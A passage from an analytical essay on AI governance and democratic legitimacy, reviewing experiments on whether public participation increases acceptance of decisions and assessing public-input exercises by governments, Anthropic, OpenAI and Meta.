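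Somebody then has to check that the summary is honest. Norway's parliament elects a committee of seven to oversee the intelligence services. Its members, who cannot be sitting legislators, come from varied backgrounds and hold security clearances. They inspect the services' files and report publicly to parliament. US federal guidelines have long required the committees that review certain genetic research to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. A small lay panel with security clearances could do similar work inside AI companies, alongside technical evaluators.

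Such a panel might come to share the company's outlook after a few years of working with its staff, and replacing members more often would leave the panel with less experience. Everyone else would also have to defer to the panel blindly, as Lafont fears, but only on whether a model was above or below a threshold that an assembly had already set in public.

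## Whether participation makes people accept decisions as legitimate

Advocates of public participation often expect it to make unwelcome decisions easier to accept. On this view, people who wanted a strict limit on frontier models would more readily accept a looser one if a citizens' assembly had chosen it than if a company had. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues note in *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (2026) that researchers often associate assemblies and similar schemes with greater trust in institutions. Experiments give the idea some support, but people seem to care much more about getting the result they wanted.

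The experiments measure perceived legitimacy, so they cannot show whether a decision is democratically legitimate. Wielinga and Buijsman object to exclusion because it lets some people dominate others, and this objection does not depend on participation making anyone more contented. But the evidence matters a great deal to the instrumental case for participation, the argument that it makes the public calmer and more willing to accept decisions.

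### How the experiments work

We can learn little from comparing a country before and after it tries participation. Rose cites a claim by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, that new digital tools and a change in how the government dealt with citizens raised trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. But Taiwan also changed its president and ruling party in 2016 and had only seven Covid deaths in 2020, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the rise came from participation.

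A survey experiment avoids this problem by describing a decision to a few hundred people and randomly choosing which version each person reads. Half may read that voters decided the matter in a referendum, and half that officials did. Because the groups are random, they should be about equal in age, trust and strength of opinion, so any large difference in their answers probably comes from the procedure they read about.

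To separate the effect of the procedure from that of the outcome, researchers also ask people beforehand what they want, and then vary who wins. Suppose winners rate a decision 8 out of 10 if an assembly made it and 7.5 if a ministry did, while losers rate it 5 and 4.5. Using an assembly raises the rating by half a point, and winning raises it by three.

### Winning matters more than the procedure

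*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, by the Swedish researchers Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), reports 27 experiments and a follow-up. In 18 of the experiments, people read about an imaginary decision, most often on whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, the researchers gave high school classes about $290 each to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration, and varied how the class made the choice.

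Participants then answered two questions on seven-point scales: "How fair do you think matters were when the decision was made?" and "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

In one experiment, 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station read about a ban on religious symbols. People who read that voters had decided the matter in a referendum scored 0.097 higher on acceptance (about 0.6 of a point on the original scale) than people who read that expert administrators had decided it. Those who got the result they wanted scored 0.397 higher (about 2.4 points) than those who did not.

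The referendum had so little effect on acceptance because it worked indirectly, by making the procedure seem fairer. It raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and a rise in perceived fairness from 0 to 1 went with a rise in acceptance of 0.378. Multiplying the two gives a rise in acceptance of 0.108, less than half the gain in perceived fairness. Winners also rated the procedure 0.196 fairer than losers did, although chance had decided who won, so some of the apparent respect for a fair process is satisfaction with the result.

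Across all 27 experiments, winning raised acceptance by 0.33 on average and the procedure raised it by 0.04. Only seven of the procedures made a statistically significant difference, and six of those replaced experts or elected representatives with a direct vote. The seventh was a fair vote, compared with one in which the researchers helped the losing side by making the class vote again. Two experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found that people thought a decision much more acceptable if it went their way.

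The smaller comparisons give little support to either side of the debate about AI. Whether experts or elected representatives made a decision rarely affected how willing people were to accept it. But students were also about as willing to accept a decision from elected representatives as from representatives drawn by lot, as in a citizens' assembly.

Most of the participants were teenagers, and many of the experiments were small. The follow-up was therefore a survey of 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited panel about a local ban on begging, a heated issue in Sweden at the time. A referendum raised acceptance by 0.024 compared with a decision by the local council, while winning raised it by 0.416. Allowing for chance, the referendum's true effect could have been as high as 0.06, about a seventh of the effect of winning.

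Most Swedes also trust their government, so its existing procedures may leave little room for improvement. An experiment in Indonesia was more encouraging. In 2010, the economist Benjamin Olken reported the results of randomly assigning 49 villages to choose local development projects either by a direct vote or at a meeting of representatives. Villagers were much more satisfied after a direct vote, even though the two methods led to largely similar projects. Voting on a project they would use may affect people more than reading about a referendum in a questionnaire.

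Esaiasson and colleagues also accept that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over the years, even if they hardly change how people react to a single decision. This matters for AI because a regulator would have to revise its risk thresholds repeatedly. A company or agency that people distrusted might find each revision harder to defend.

### Citizens' assemblies and people who lose

Ireland is a good place to test how people react to a citizens' assembly they did not take part in, because about two-thirds of its voters have heard of the one that considered abortion. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, surveyed 1,309 Irish citizens in December 2020 and January 2021. They asked each respondent's view on a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, then said that the final decision had gone against that view. Because every respondent lost, the experiment measures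 how much a procedure helps losers accept a decision, but cannot compare that with the effect of winning.

When parliament decided without an assembly, losers rated the fairness of the process at about 4.7 out of 10 and their acceptance of the decision at about 5.5. The table shows how much each change to the procedure added on average.

| Change to the procedure | Perceived fairness | Acceptance of the decision |
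|---|---|---|
| An assembly gave advice and the final decision followed it | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly gave advice and the final decision went against it | +0.45 | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Voters made the final decision in a referendum | +1.49 | +1.17 |

A citizens' assembly increased acceptance of a decision, but a referendum increased it about twice as much, even when the assembly's advice was followed. Acceptance was highest when both were used. People on the losing side rated their acceptance at about 7.1 when the assembly's advice had won a referendum, compared with 5.5 when parliament had decided alone. Ireland also used an assembly and a referendum to settle its abortion law.

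The design leaves some doubt about why the assembly helped. Since every respondent got a decision they opposed, an assembly that got its way had always disagreed with them. Some people may have accepted the decision because they became less sure of their own view after a group of ordinary citizens studied the question and reached the opposite conclusion. That would satisfy a government that only wants acceptance, but Lafont would object that these people were deferring to the assembly without having heard its reasons.

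Overruling the assembly did no measurable harm in Ireland, and it made no significant difference whether politicians or voters did so. But *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* cites a 2023 study by van Dijk and Lefevere in which the gain in legitimacy turned into a loss when the authorities did not carry out the recommendations. That should worry anyone planning an assembly on AI, because governments often do not carry out what assemblies recommend. The French government rejected 53 per cent of its climate convention's recommendations and weakened or otherwise changed another 37 per cent, according to a count cited by Germann and colleagues.

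In Ireland, the benefits appeared mainly among people who had little trust in politicians. Citizens' assemblies may therefore be promising for AI, because few people trust the companies and governments now in charge of it.

It is less clear whether the results would carry over to an issue as grave as catastrophic risk. Esaiasson and colleagues describe earlier survey experiments on risk management in Switzerland and the United States, in which Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found that procedures made no difference when people thought an issue important. Germann and colleagues, however, found that procedures mattered just as much whether or not people thought the issue important. Other research suggests that people with a strong moral conviction about the right outcome care little about how the decision is made. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone is unlikely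 to accept it just because a well-run assembly voted for it.

### Consulting organised groups

Regulators consult companies and campaign groups far more often than they hold assemblies. In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) tested whether such consultation makes regulators' rules more acceptable. They showed 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders one of five invented newspaper articles each. In every article, the European Environment Agency proposed organic packaging for all food. The articles differed only in whom the agency had consulted.

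Citizens rated the procedure at 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 when there was no consultation. Consulting a committee of business groups added 0.01, which was not statistically significant. A committee of consumer groups added 0.08, an open public consultation added 0.09, and a committee with both business and consumer groups added 0.17. People seem to have cared more about whether both business and consumer groups were guaranteed a hearing than about whether anyone could comment.

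Company leaders also gave the mixed committee their highest rating, 0.44, compared with 0.25 for no consultation. They did not clearly prefer a committee of their own representatives to a committee of consumer groups.

But none of this made people like the packaging rule more. Citizens rated the decision at about 0.71 whichever article they had read, and company leaders at about 0.60. People's politics mattered more, with those on the right liking the rule less.

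Beyers and Arras still see a role for consultation, because right-wing citizens who approved of the procedure were much more likely to accept the rule. But the study did not randomly assign approval of the procedure, so people may have approved of it because they liked the rule. The study's figures suggest this. A rise in approval of the procedure from 0 to 1 went with a rise of 0.51 in acceptance of the decision. If approval had caused acceptance, the mixed committee, which raised approval by 0.17, should have raised acceptance by nearly 0.09. It did not raise acceptance at all, with a margin of error of about 0.04.

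The result for company leaders is especially relevant to AI because only developers have to comply with a risk threshold. If consultation is meant to win compliance, it has to work on developers, and the Belgian company leaders liked being consulted but did not view the rule more favourably as a result. However, the sample was small, and only 4.4 per cent of the company leaders invited took part. The general public's acceptance matters in other ways, such as whether voters punish the government that set the threshold.

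In experiments in Britain, the United States and Germany, *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making* (Rasmussen and Reher, 2022) found that consulting interest groups did less for perceived legitimacy when some types of group took part more than others. An AI regulator that consulted mostly developers could therefore gain little perceived legitimacy from doing so.

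Giving reasons may be an easier way to gain acceptance than participation. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that decision-makers who met behind closed doors could make people more willing to accept the process by carefully explaining their decision afterwards. Letting people watch the whole discussion worked better only if the discussion was respectful and well argued. This suggests that a regulator could gain acceptance even if it has to keep some of its evidence secret. It also supports delegation, since an expert agency can give reasons without public participation.

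### Control over an algorithm

People may react more strongly when they can change a result themselves. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked 71 people in 23 groups to use an algorithm to divide food such as chocolate bars and crisps. Each person entered how much they wanted each item, and the algorithm proposed a division. The researchers explained how the algorithm worked, showed everyone's preferences and shares, and then let people change the division, first on their own and then as a group. Participants kept the food.

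According to Wielinga and Buijsman, explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer. Letting groups change the division did, although 80 per cent of them left it unchanged. Most people therefore came to think the process fairer without getting more of the food they wanted, so a better outcome cannot explain the change.

Wielinga and Buijsman think it helped that people could discuss the division and see that no better one was available. They acknowledge another explanation, which is that participants tried the alternatives and realised the algorithm had already found the best division. In that case, a convincing demonstration might have worked as well as giving them control. The experiment cannot settle this because everyone went through the same steps, and there was no comparison group without the power to make changes.

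The groups also averaged only about three members, so each person had a real chance of changing the result. In a country of 50 million, hardly anyone could have that much influence over a risk threshold.

If people feel better about a system because they could change it, a developer could exploit the finding by offering them controls that it expects hardly anyone to use. The psychologist Robert MacCoun warned in 2005 that people's strong liking for fair procedures lets others manipulate them.

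Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2022 study by Martin and Waldman in which people did not see an algorithm's decision as legitimate if it rested on arbitrary or morally objectionable grounds, even when the outcome was favourable. A favourable outcome did make the decision seem more legitimate when the grounds were sound. People might similarly reject a safe model if they learned that its developer had set the risk threshold to suit a launch date.

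### Whom people trust to set the rules

In Britain, people want strong rules and doubt that their government will put them first. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that favours stronger AI regulation, polled 1,928 British adults in late 2025. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports the results for the institute:

- 89 per cent agreed that companies should hold AI products back until these are "proved to be safe", even at the cost of delay.
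- 38 per cent thought it important to keep up with other countries on AI, even if this means lighter rules.
- 84 per cent worried that, in its approach to AI rules, the government was putting the technology sector's needs before the public's.
- 51 per cent said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.
- 89 per cent said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1 per cent said it was "not at all" important.

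Some of these figures probably overstate how firm people's opinions are. People tend to agree with interviewers' statements, and few would object to a product being "proved to be safe" until they learned the drawbacks of requiring that proof. Wording can change such answers considerably. But the second question also mentioned a drawback, and only a minority would accept lighter rules for the sake of competition.

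The poll gives some support to both sides. Parker reports that the people who most expect AI to affect them badly, including older people and those without degrees, also feel least able to influence how AI is governed. That suggests an unmet demand for participation. But nearly everybody endorsed independent regulation, and an independent regulator is usually a body of appointed specialists. People may have meant independence from the companies, from ministers or from both.

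Americans seem to feel much the same. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 44 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent did not. Rose, writing in June 2026, says nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue regulation. He also cites a survey that put independent experts ahead of the federal government and industry on AI guardrails, but he gives neither its figures nor its question.

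Democrats and independents in that survey were much less likely to trust the federal government, which Rose attributes to Republican control of Washington. If he is right, their distrust might fade after the next change of government. It might also spread to the experts if voters came to see them as the president's appointees. In an experiment with Dutch citizens about the European Food Safety Authority, *Citizens perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* found that expertise made the agency seem more legitimate and a bad reputation made it seem less so.

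### Wanting a voice and trusting experts

These findings are awkward for both advocates of participation and defenders of delegation. People asked whom they trust with AI's guardrails choose experts, although advocates of participation say the public wants a share in decisions about AI. Defenders of delegation can welcome that result, but they hold that experts get their authority from an elected government, which many of the same people distrust.

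*Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, may explain some of this. They argued that most Americans do not want to spend much time on politics, and that they mainly want to know that the people in charge are not serving themselves and would get involved only to stop that. On this reading, people who favour independent experts want someone whom the AI companies have not bought, and they might be happy to leave the rest to a regulator they could trust.

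Michael Neblo and colleagues replied in 2010 that people dislike politics only in its current form. They found that many Americans were willing to take part in serious discussions with their representatives, and that people put off by ordinary party politics were among the most willing. If the same is true of AI, people who seem content to leave decisions to experts may never have been offered a better way to take part.

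The polls don't show which of these explanations is right, because people can trust experts more than politicians or companies and still want a say. In the Gothenburg experiment, people thought a referendum was considerably fairer than a decision by experts. Someone might want specialists to test the models and voters to decide how much danger to accept, but a question about who should handle AI's guardrails would not reveal that.

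An experiment could test whether public participation makes people more willing to accept a decision they dislike. Researchers might ask people what limit they want on the risk from frontier models, then tell each of four groups that a different body (a company, a minister, an expert agency or a citizens' assembly) has set a limit other than the one they wanted. A fifth group would read that an assembly had set the limit and an expert agency would enforce it. Anthis and colleagues ran a related experiment on AI safety budgets, but it compared ways of collecting people's views, not the bodies that might decide. If the fifth group accepted the unwelcome limit no more readily than the group told only about the agency, governments would have little reason to hold an assembly for the sake of acceptance.

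## What public-input exercises on AI have found and changed

Public participation could improve decisions about AI or give people some control over them, even if it does little to make people accept decisions they dislike. Governments and AI companies have run enough exercises since 2023 to give some idea of whether it does. These exercises have gathered many opinions, but few decisions have changed as a result. Most of the questions have been about how AI should behave, and far fewer about how much danger a model may pose.

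### Three government consultations

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. For each, they asked how and when the government approached its citizens, what it gave them to read, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section, who took part, and whether it showed that it had used what participants said.

The American consultation dealt most directly with safety. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about the risks and benefits of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. Colombia's science ministry sought comments on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically, and Australia's industry department sought comments on a discussion paper about responsible AI.

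| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it asked | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| What it gave people to read | Background, definitions, and nine questions with 52 sub-questions | The draft roadmap, which was hard to find | A discussion paper and further reading |
| How it sought a wide audience | Speeches in Washington and an official notice | Its website, social media and invitations to public bodies | Its website and 12 meetings |
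| Who responded | 326, of whom 74% were individuals | 73, of whom 58% were academics | 510; individuals sent 36% of the published responses |
| How it showed that it used the comments | It said that it had listened | It said that they had improved the roadmap | It published a report linking concerns to planned actions |

About one in a million Americans responded, compared with one in 700,000 Colombians and one in 50,000 Australians. A low response rate may not matter by itself, but Aaronson and Moreno think that people who answer official notices tend to be insiders whom the government already hears from.

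Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and added the relevant ones. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes that came from the public. This suggests more strongly than the short turnaround that the comments had little influence, since six days is long enough to read 73 responses.

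In the American case, anonymous contributors strongly favoured open models. In July 2024 the NTIA recommended that the government monitor such models but not restrict them for the time being. The contributors largely got what they wanted, but so did Meta and other companies that publish their models. Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in the agency's report to show how it had been influenced by the comments, so we can't tell whether the comments made any difference.

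Australia's consultation did best. Its 12 meetings drew 549 attendances, in addition to the written responses. It may have been helped by the scandal over "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. A royal commission reported on the scheme during the consultation. In January 2024 the government published what it had heard and set up a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails, which many respondents had wanted.

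Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, because none really changed its policies. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which did something people had asked for, though this was a committee of experts, which worked until September 2024. That month the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

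Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32 per cent of respondents, on average across member countries, thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### The public's rules for Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having them judge possible responses against a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it joined the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public input into technology, to see what would happen if the public wrote the list. They invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The method's appeal, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*,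 is that written principles steer a model's behaviour directly.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which 1,002 participants each voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 short statements and could then add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but did not discuss the statements with one another. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything outside the exercise's scope, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not make a model do that.

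The researchers chose among the remaining statements by using the votes to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored about 0.72 or more. A statement that 99 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agree with scores about 0.5 and fails. If the first group is twice as large as the second, that statement would easily pass a majority vote, because 83 per cent of all participants support it.

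*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, but it protects only minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group. If 3 per cent of people object to a rule on religious grounds and are spread evenly across both groups, the rule still scores about 0.94.

Participants mostly agreed. On the median statement, the gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points. Much of this agreement was easy to reach, though, because participants could vote for a respectful AI without giving up anything else. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. Deciding how much risk to accept involves such a conflict, so the agreement is poor evidence that people would agree on a risk threshold.

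About half of the public's ideas also appeared in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The public's rules also more often encouraged good behaviour than Anthropic's, which concentrated on avoiding bad behaviour.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, and did equally well at maths and language. Human raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's rules on harmlessness. The difference of 22 Elo points, which was only just statistically significant, means raters would choose that model about 53 per cent of the time.

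The model with the public's rules was for research only, but *Democratic AI is Possible* reports that Anthropic also used one of the public's clauses, on respect for people with disabilities, to train a model that it released. The company added the clause in 2024. This change was small, but the American and Colombian consultations have not been shown to produce even that much.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

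In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test ways of asking the public how AI should behave. OpenAI reported that the teams had trouble recruiting people with little access to technology, combining diverse views into a coherent result, and making their methods open enough for the public to trust.

For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to divisive requests, such as a request for advice about abortion. They reported that 89 per cent of participants felt well represented and that 89 per cent thought the result fair, even if other people did not judge their value the wisest. These are high figures for perceived legitimacy, but the participants had no power over ChatGPT, so nobody had to live with a result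 they disliked.

OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to bring public input into its own work. The team focused on the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes some changes in the Spec to pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes another survey, of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI had chosen prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and each participant reviewed between five and 20 of them. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their ranking. They had to be able to read English, which ruled out most of the world's population.

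OpenAI reports that participants agreed with the Model Spec about 80 per cent of the time. Participants ranked answers without having read the Spec, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that ranked the same answers according to it. The model may have matched people's choices partly because OpenAI had already trained it on data about human preferences. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

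Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI had some good reasons for caution. A person who ranks one answer to one user has no reason to think about the effects of a chatbot tailoring political persuasion to millions of voters. OpenAI also points out that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence. But OpenAI designed the exercise and could have asked participants to weigh these considerations.

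The public also had the least influence over the most important rules. The Model Spec is a hierarchy of rules, and OpenAI says it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels, especially to rules that neither users nor developers can override. Those rules include many of the limits on dangerous help, so people had less say over safety than over matters such as the chatbot's tone.

In later work, participants rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. But OpenAI did not show these suggestions to other participants, so if one person thought of a danger that the others had missed, they could not support the idea or argue against it.

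### What participants learned

Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI's August 2025 report gives any measure of what participants learned. Anthropic's exercise screened out people who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. Huang and colleagues say they tried to teach participants about the subject in pilot studies but still got poor data. They assumed the screening would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure also suggests the screening could have excluded a large minority of adults, who are also affected by AI.

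Meta's Community Forums are better suited to measuring how people's views change, because participants discussed the questions in small groups. Meta ran them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which usually surveys people before and after they deliberate. Landemore describes one in 2022 on harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and two on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, with more than 1,000 people each. Participants in the later forums discussed, among other topics, how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep people's data.

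Meta's 2023 forum brought together people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human or that remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Conditional answers like these are more useful to a company than a simple yes or no. But Meta had chosen the subject and had already decided to build the chatbots.

The best evidence that the Stanford method changes minds comes from outside AI. In 2019 more than 500 American voters met for a long weekend to discuss issues such as immigration and health care. James Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2021 that the Democrats and Republicans among them moved much closer together on policy than those in a comparison group did. Meta's participants met online for a shorter time, so they may have changed their minds less.

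Two citizens' juries in England in 2019 show that lay people can also weigh trade-offs in AI. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported that 36 people spent five days considering whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Britain's data protection regulator helped commission the juries and drew on their findings in guidance it published in 2020.

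This small exercise probably had more influence than the larger ones because a regulator had asked a specific question and was about to write guidance on it. The same format could work for setting a risk threshold, since jurors would have to say what they would give up for more safety.

No official had asked the People's Panel on AI for recommendations. Connected by Data, which now coordinates the Citizens' Track campaign, brought 11 members of the public to London in the week of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They attended talks and debates around the summit, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. These included a British system of AI governance that put citizens at the heart of decisions, and training to help people through changes at work.

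The panel's eleven members could not represent a country, and the government had not promised to respond to them. But the panel showed that people with no special knowledge could follow a week of expert debate and reach their own conclusions. Its members were also freer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's participants to decide what mattered, because nobody had limited them to the behaviour of one chatbot.

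### From advice to binding power

*Democratic AI is Possible* proposes "Democracy Levels" for comparing how much power such exercises give the public. The levels rank arrangements by how much of a decision a company or government has handed over to a democratic process. The examples in the table apply them to deciding how much danger a model is allowed to pose.

| Level | Who has the power | Example |
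|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company or government decides alone | Executives set a risk threshold |
| 1 | The public informs the decision | A citizens' assembly suggests a threshold, and executives use what they like |
| 2 | The public writes the decision, which takes effect unless the authority rejects or amends it under rules fixed in advance | The assembly's threshold applies unless the board rejects it on grounds it has already published |
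| 3 | The public's decision is binding if it is feasible | The assembly's threshold applies, and the board has no veto |
| 4 | Binding public decisions also start automatically | An assembly meets whenever a model reaches a new level of danger |
| 5 | The democratic system also controls when and how the public decides | Several public bodies, each checking the others, can change who sets thresholds and how |

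The paper treats Anthropic's exercise as a move from Level 0 to Level 1. To reach Level 2, Anthropic would have had to fix in advance how it would combine, reword, accept or reject the public's statements. The public's rules would have applied by default, and Anthropic would have had to justify leaving any out. Instead, it could adopt one clause without explaining what was wrong with the others. At Level 3, it would have promised to adopt all the public's rules, as long as that was feasible.

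Meta's Community Forums are at Level 1 because they only inform its policies and products. Its Oversight Board is at Level 4 because it makes binding decisions about individual posts, although its advice on general policy is only at Level 1. Meta has therefore given more power to an appointed board, which it did not design to represent the public, than to the representative group of the public in its forums.

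A higher level is not always better, and the paper cautions against giving binding power to a process whose participants are uninformed or easy to manipulate. That caution applies to Anthropic's exercise, in which each person voted on a few dozen short statements without hearing evidence or having to address conflicts between the statements. Anthropic sensibly treated the votes as advice, since binding votes would have required it to train models on rules that nobody had considered together.

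That defence would not cover a well-run assembly on risk. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, when they cannot reasonably avoid the effects, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. One of its examples is deciding what safety thresholds a model must meet before release. The companies have instead tried public input mainly on how chatbots talk, which users can at least avoid by switching to another product.

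A company also can't easily bind itself. If Anthropic promised to obey an assembly, it could later rewrite that promise, as it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. A binding process would probably need a contract or statute that someone outside the company could enforce.

### Whether companies are buying legitimacy

Critics suspect that companies run these exercises to look democratic while keeping their power. In a 2025 speech summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz complained that AI companies set the agenda and exclude key questions, that the public's advice isn't binding, and that the samples are narrow. She asked whether such a process can provide genuine oversight of the organisation that commissioned it, or is a sophisticated form of "legitimacy-seeking".

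The Odyssean Institute, a research group that promotes its own method of public deliberation, compares OpenAI's grants to market research. It notes that the grants had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about what to release. OpenAI also assumed that AI would be part of the solution, because the grants were framed around how AI could help democracy, not how to develop AI democratically.

The comparison to market research fits OpenAI's later surveys even better, since a market researcher might also ask customers to rank a chatbot's answers. Most of these exercises fall somewhere between consultation and placation on the Arnstein ladder, because the companies make all the decisions.

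The institute also argues, less convincingly, that participants in Anthropic's exercise did not understand the task or the technology. As evidence, it cites statements such as a request that AI "say when it doesn't know". Some of the statements were vague, but engineers have spent years trying to make language models admit ignorance, so on this point the participants had identified a central problem.

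We can't easily tell from the companies' behaviour whether they are sincere. A company that only wanted good publicity would adopt easy suggestions and reject difficult ones, but a responsible company might also reject a popular suggestion because it was dangerous. Some of what they published does not look like publicity. OpenAI released its data and conceded that a largely automated process "may not offer enough legitimacy". Anthropic helped to publish a paper in which the public's rules produced a less biased model than Anthropic's own rules did. If the companies did hope to win public acceptance, the experiments on perceived legitimacy suggest that they gained little.

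A company's prior commitments matter more than its sincerity, because even a sincere company at Level 1 can ignore the public's advice when following it becomes expensive. At Level 3, a company cannot ignore the advice, even if it is cynical.

Landemore's complaint about Anthropic is therefore serious. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. She writes that a small internal team produced it with help from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but without input from the tens of millions of people who use the model. In 2023 Anthropic's own *Collective Constitutional AI* had raised the problem of a few developers setting a model's values "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in".

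Anthropic could have put a draft of the new document to a panel of citizens, or asked the public about the hardest conflicts between principles. It could fairly argue that the 2023 method, voting on one-line statements, could not have produced a document that explains its reasoning at length, but that does not rule out these other methods. The company was also clearly able to reach the public. Landemore notes that in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The interviews covered how people use AI and what they hope to use it for.

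Defenders of advisory exercises can argue that public advice improved a model in 2023. Members of the public raised accessibility, which Anthropic's staff had given less attention, and the model trained on the public's rules was less biased against disabled people in tests. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing only two models, and a disability charity might have suggested the same accessibility rule more cheaply. Better advice is useful, but it does not give people a fair and equal say.

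Defenders also argue that these exercises build the capacity to consult the public. *Democratic AI is Possible* compares this to building a muscle and warns that taking on too much at once can backfire. Chwalisz calls the exercises important building blocks. The organisers of Anthropic's exercise learned, for instance, that people proposed irrelevant rules until they were shown examples, and the researchers published their data and code so that others could improve on the method. A government consulting the public on AI next year would be better prepared than one that started in 2022.

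OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in collective alignment, but its public-input exercises have remained advisory. Anthropic had a working method for gathering public input by 2023 but wrote its next major constitution without using it. Three years is not long for a new kind of institution, but the companies have trained several generations of models in that time.

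A company that wanted to go further could start with a narrow question. Anthropic, for example, could ask how long it should wait before a new model helps to build the next one. A few hundred people chosen by lot could hear from Anthropic, its critics and independent evaluators, then choose a waiting period or say that no wait would make the work safe enough. The exercise would be at Level 2 if Anthropic had promised to adopt their answer or reject it only on grounds published in advance. Anthropic could still veto the answer, but it would have to do so publicly.

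## How governments describe the public when they write about AI safety

When British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, they gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This mission includes the British public only as people who might be surprised. It is an example of passive framing, in which officials protect, inform or reassure people who never decide or do anything themselves. Such wording may be a sign that a government sees the public as people to govern rather than people who help make the rules, but it may also be an ordinary way to describe a body that tests software.

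### How to find passive framing

Discourse analysts study how wording reflects and sustains power. In *The Representation of Social Actors* (1996), the linguist Theo van Leeuwen distinguished people whom writers portray as acting from those they portray as having things done to or for them. A researcher can apply this distinction to texts about AI safety by assigning each mention of the public one of five roles, then comparing how often each role appears in different texts.

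| Role of the public | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Citizens will set the risk threshold |
| Adviser | Citizens will comment on the threshold before ministers set it |
| Beneficiary | Citizens will be safer because of the threshold |
| Audience | Ministers will explain the threshold to citizens |
| Source of risk | Some citizens will misuse models that meet the threshold |

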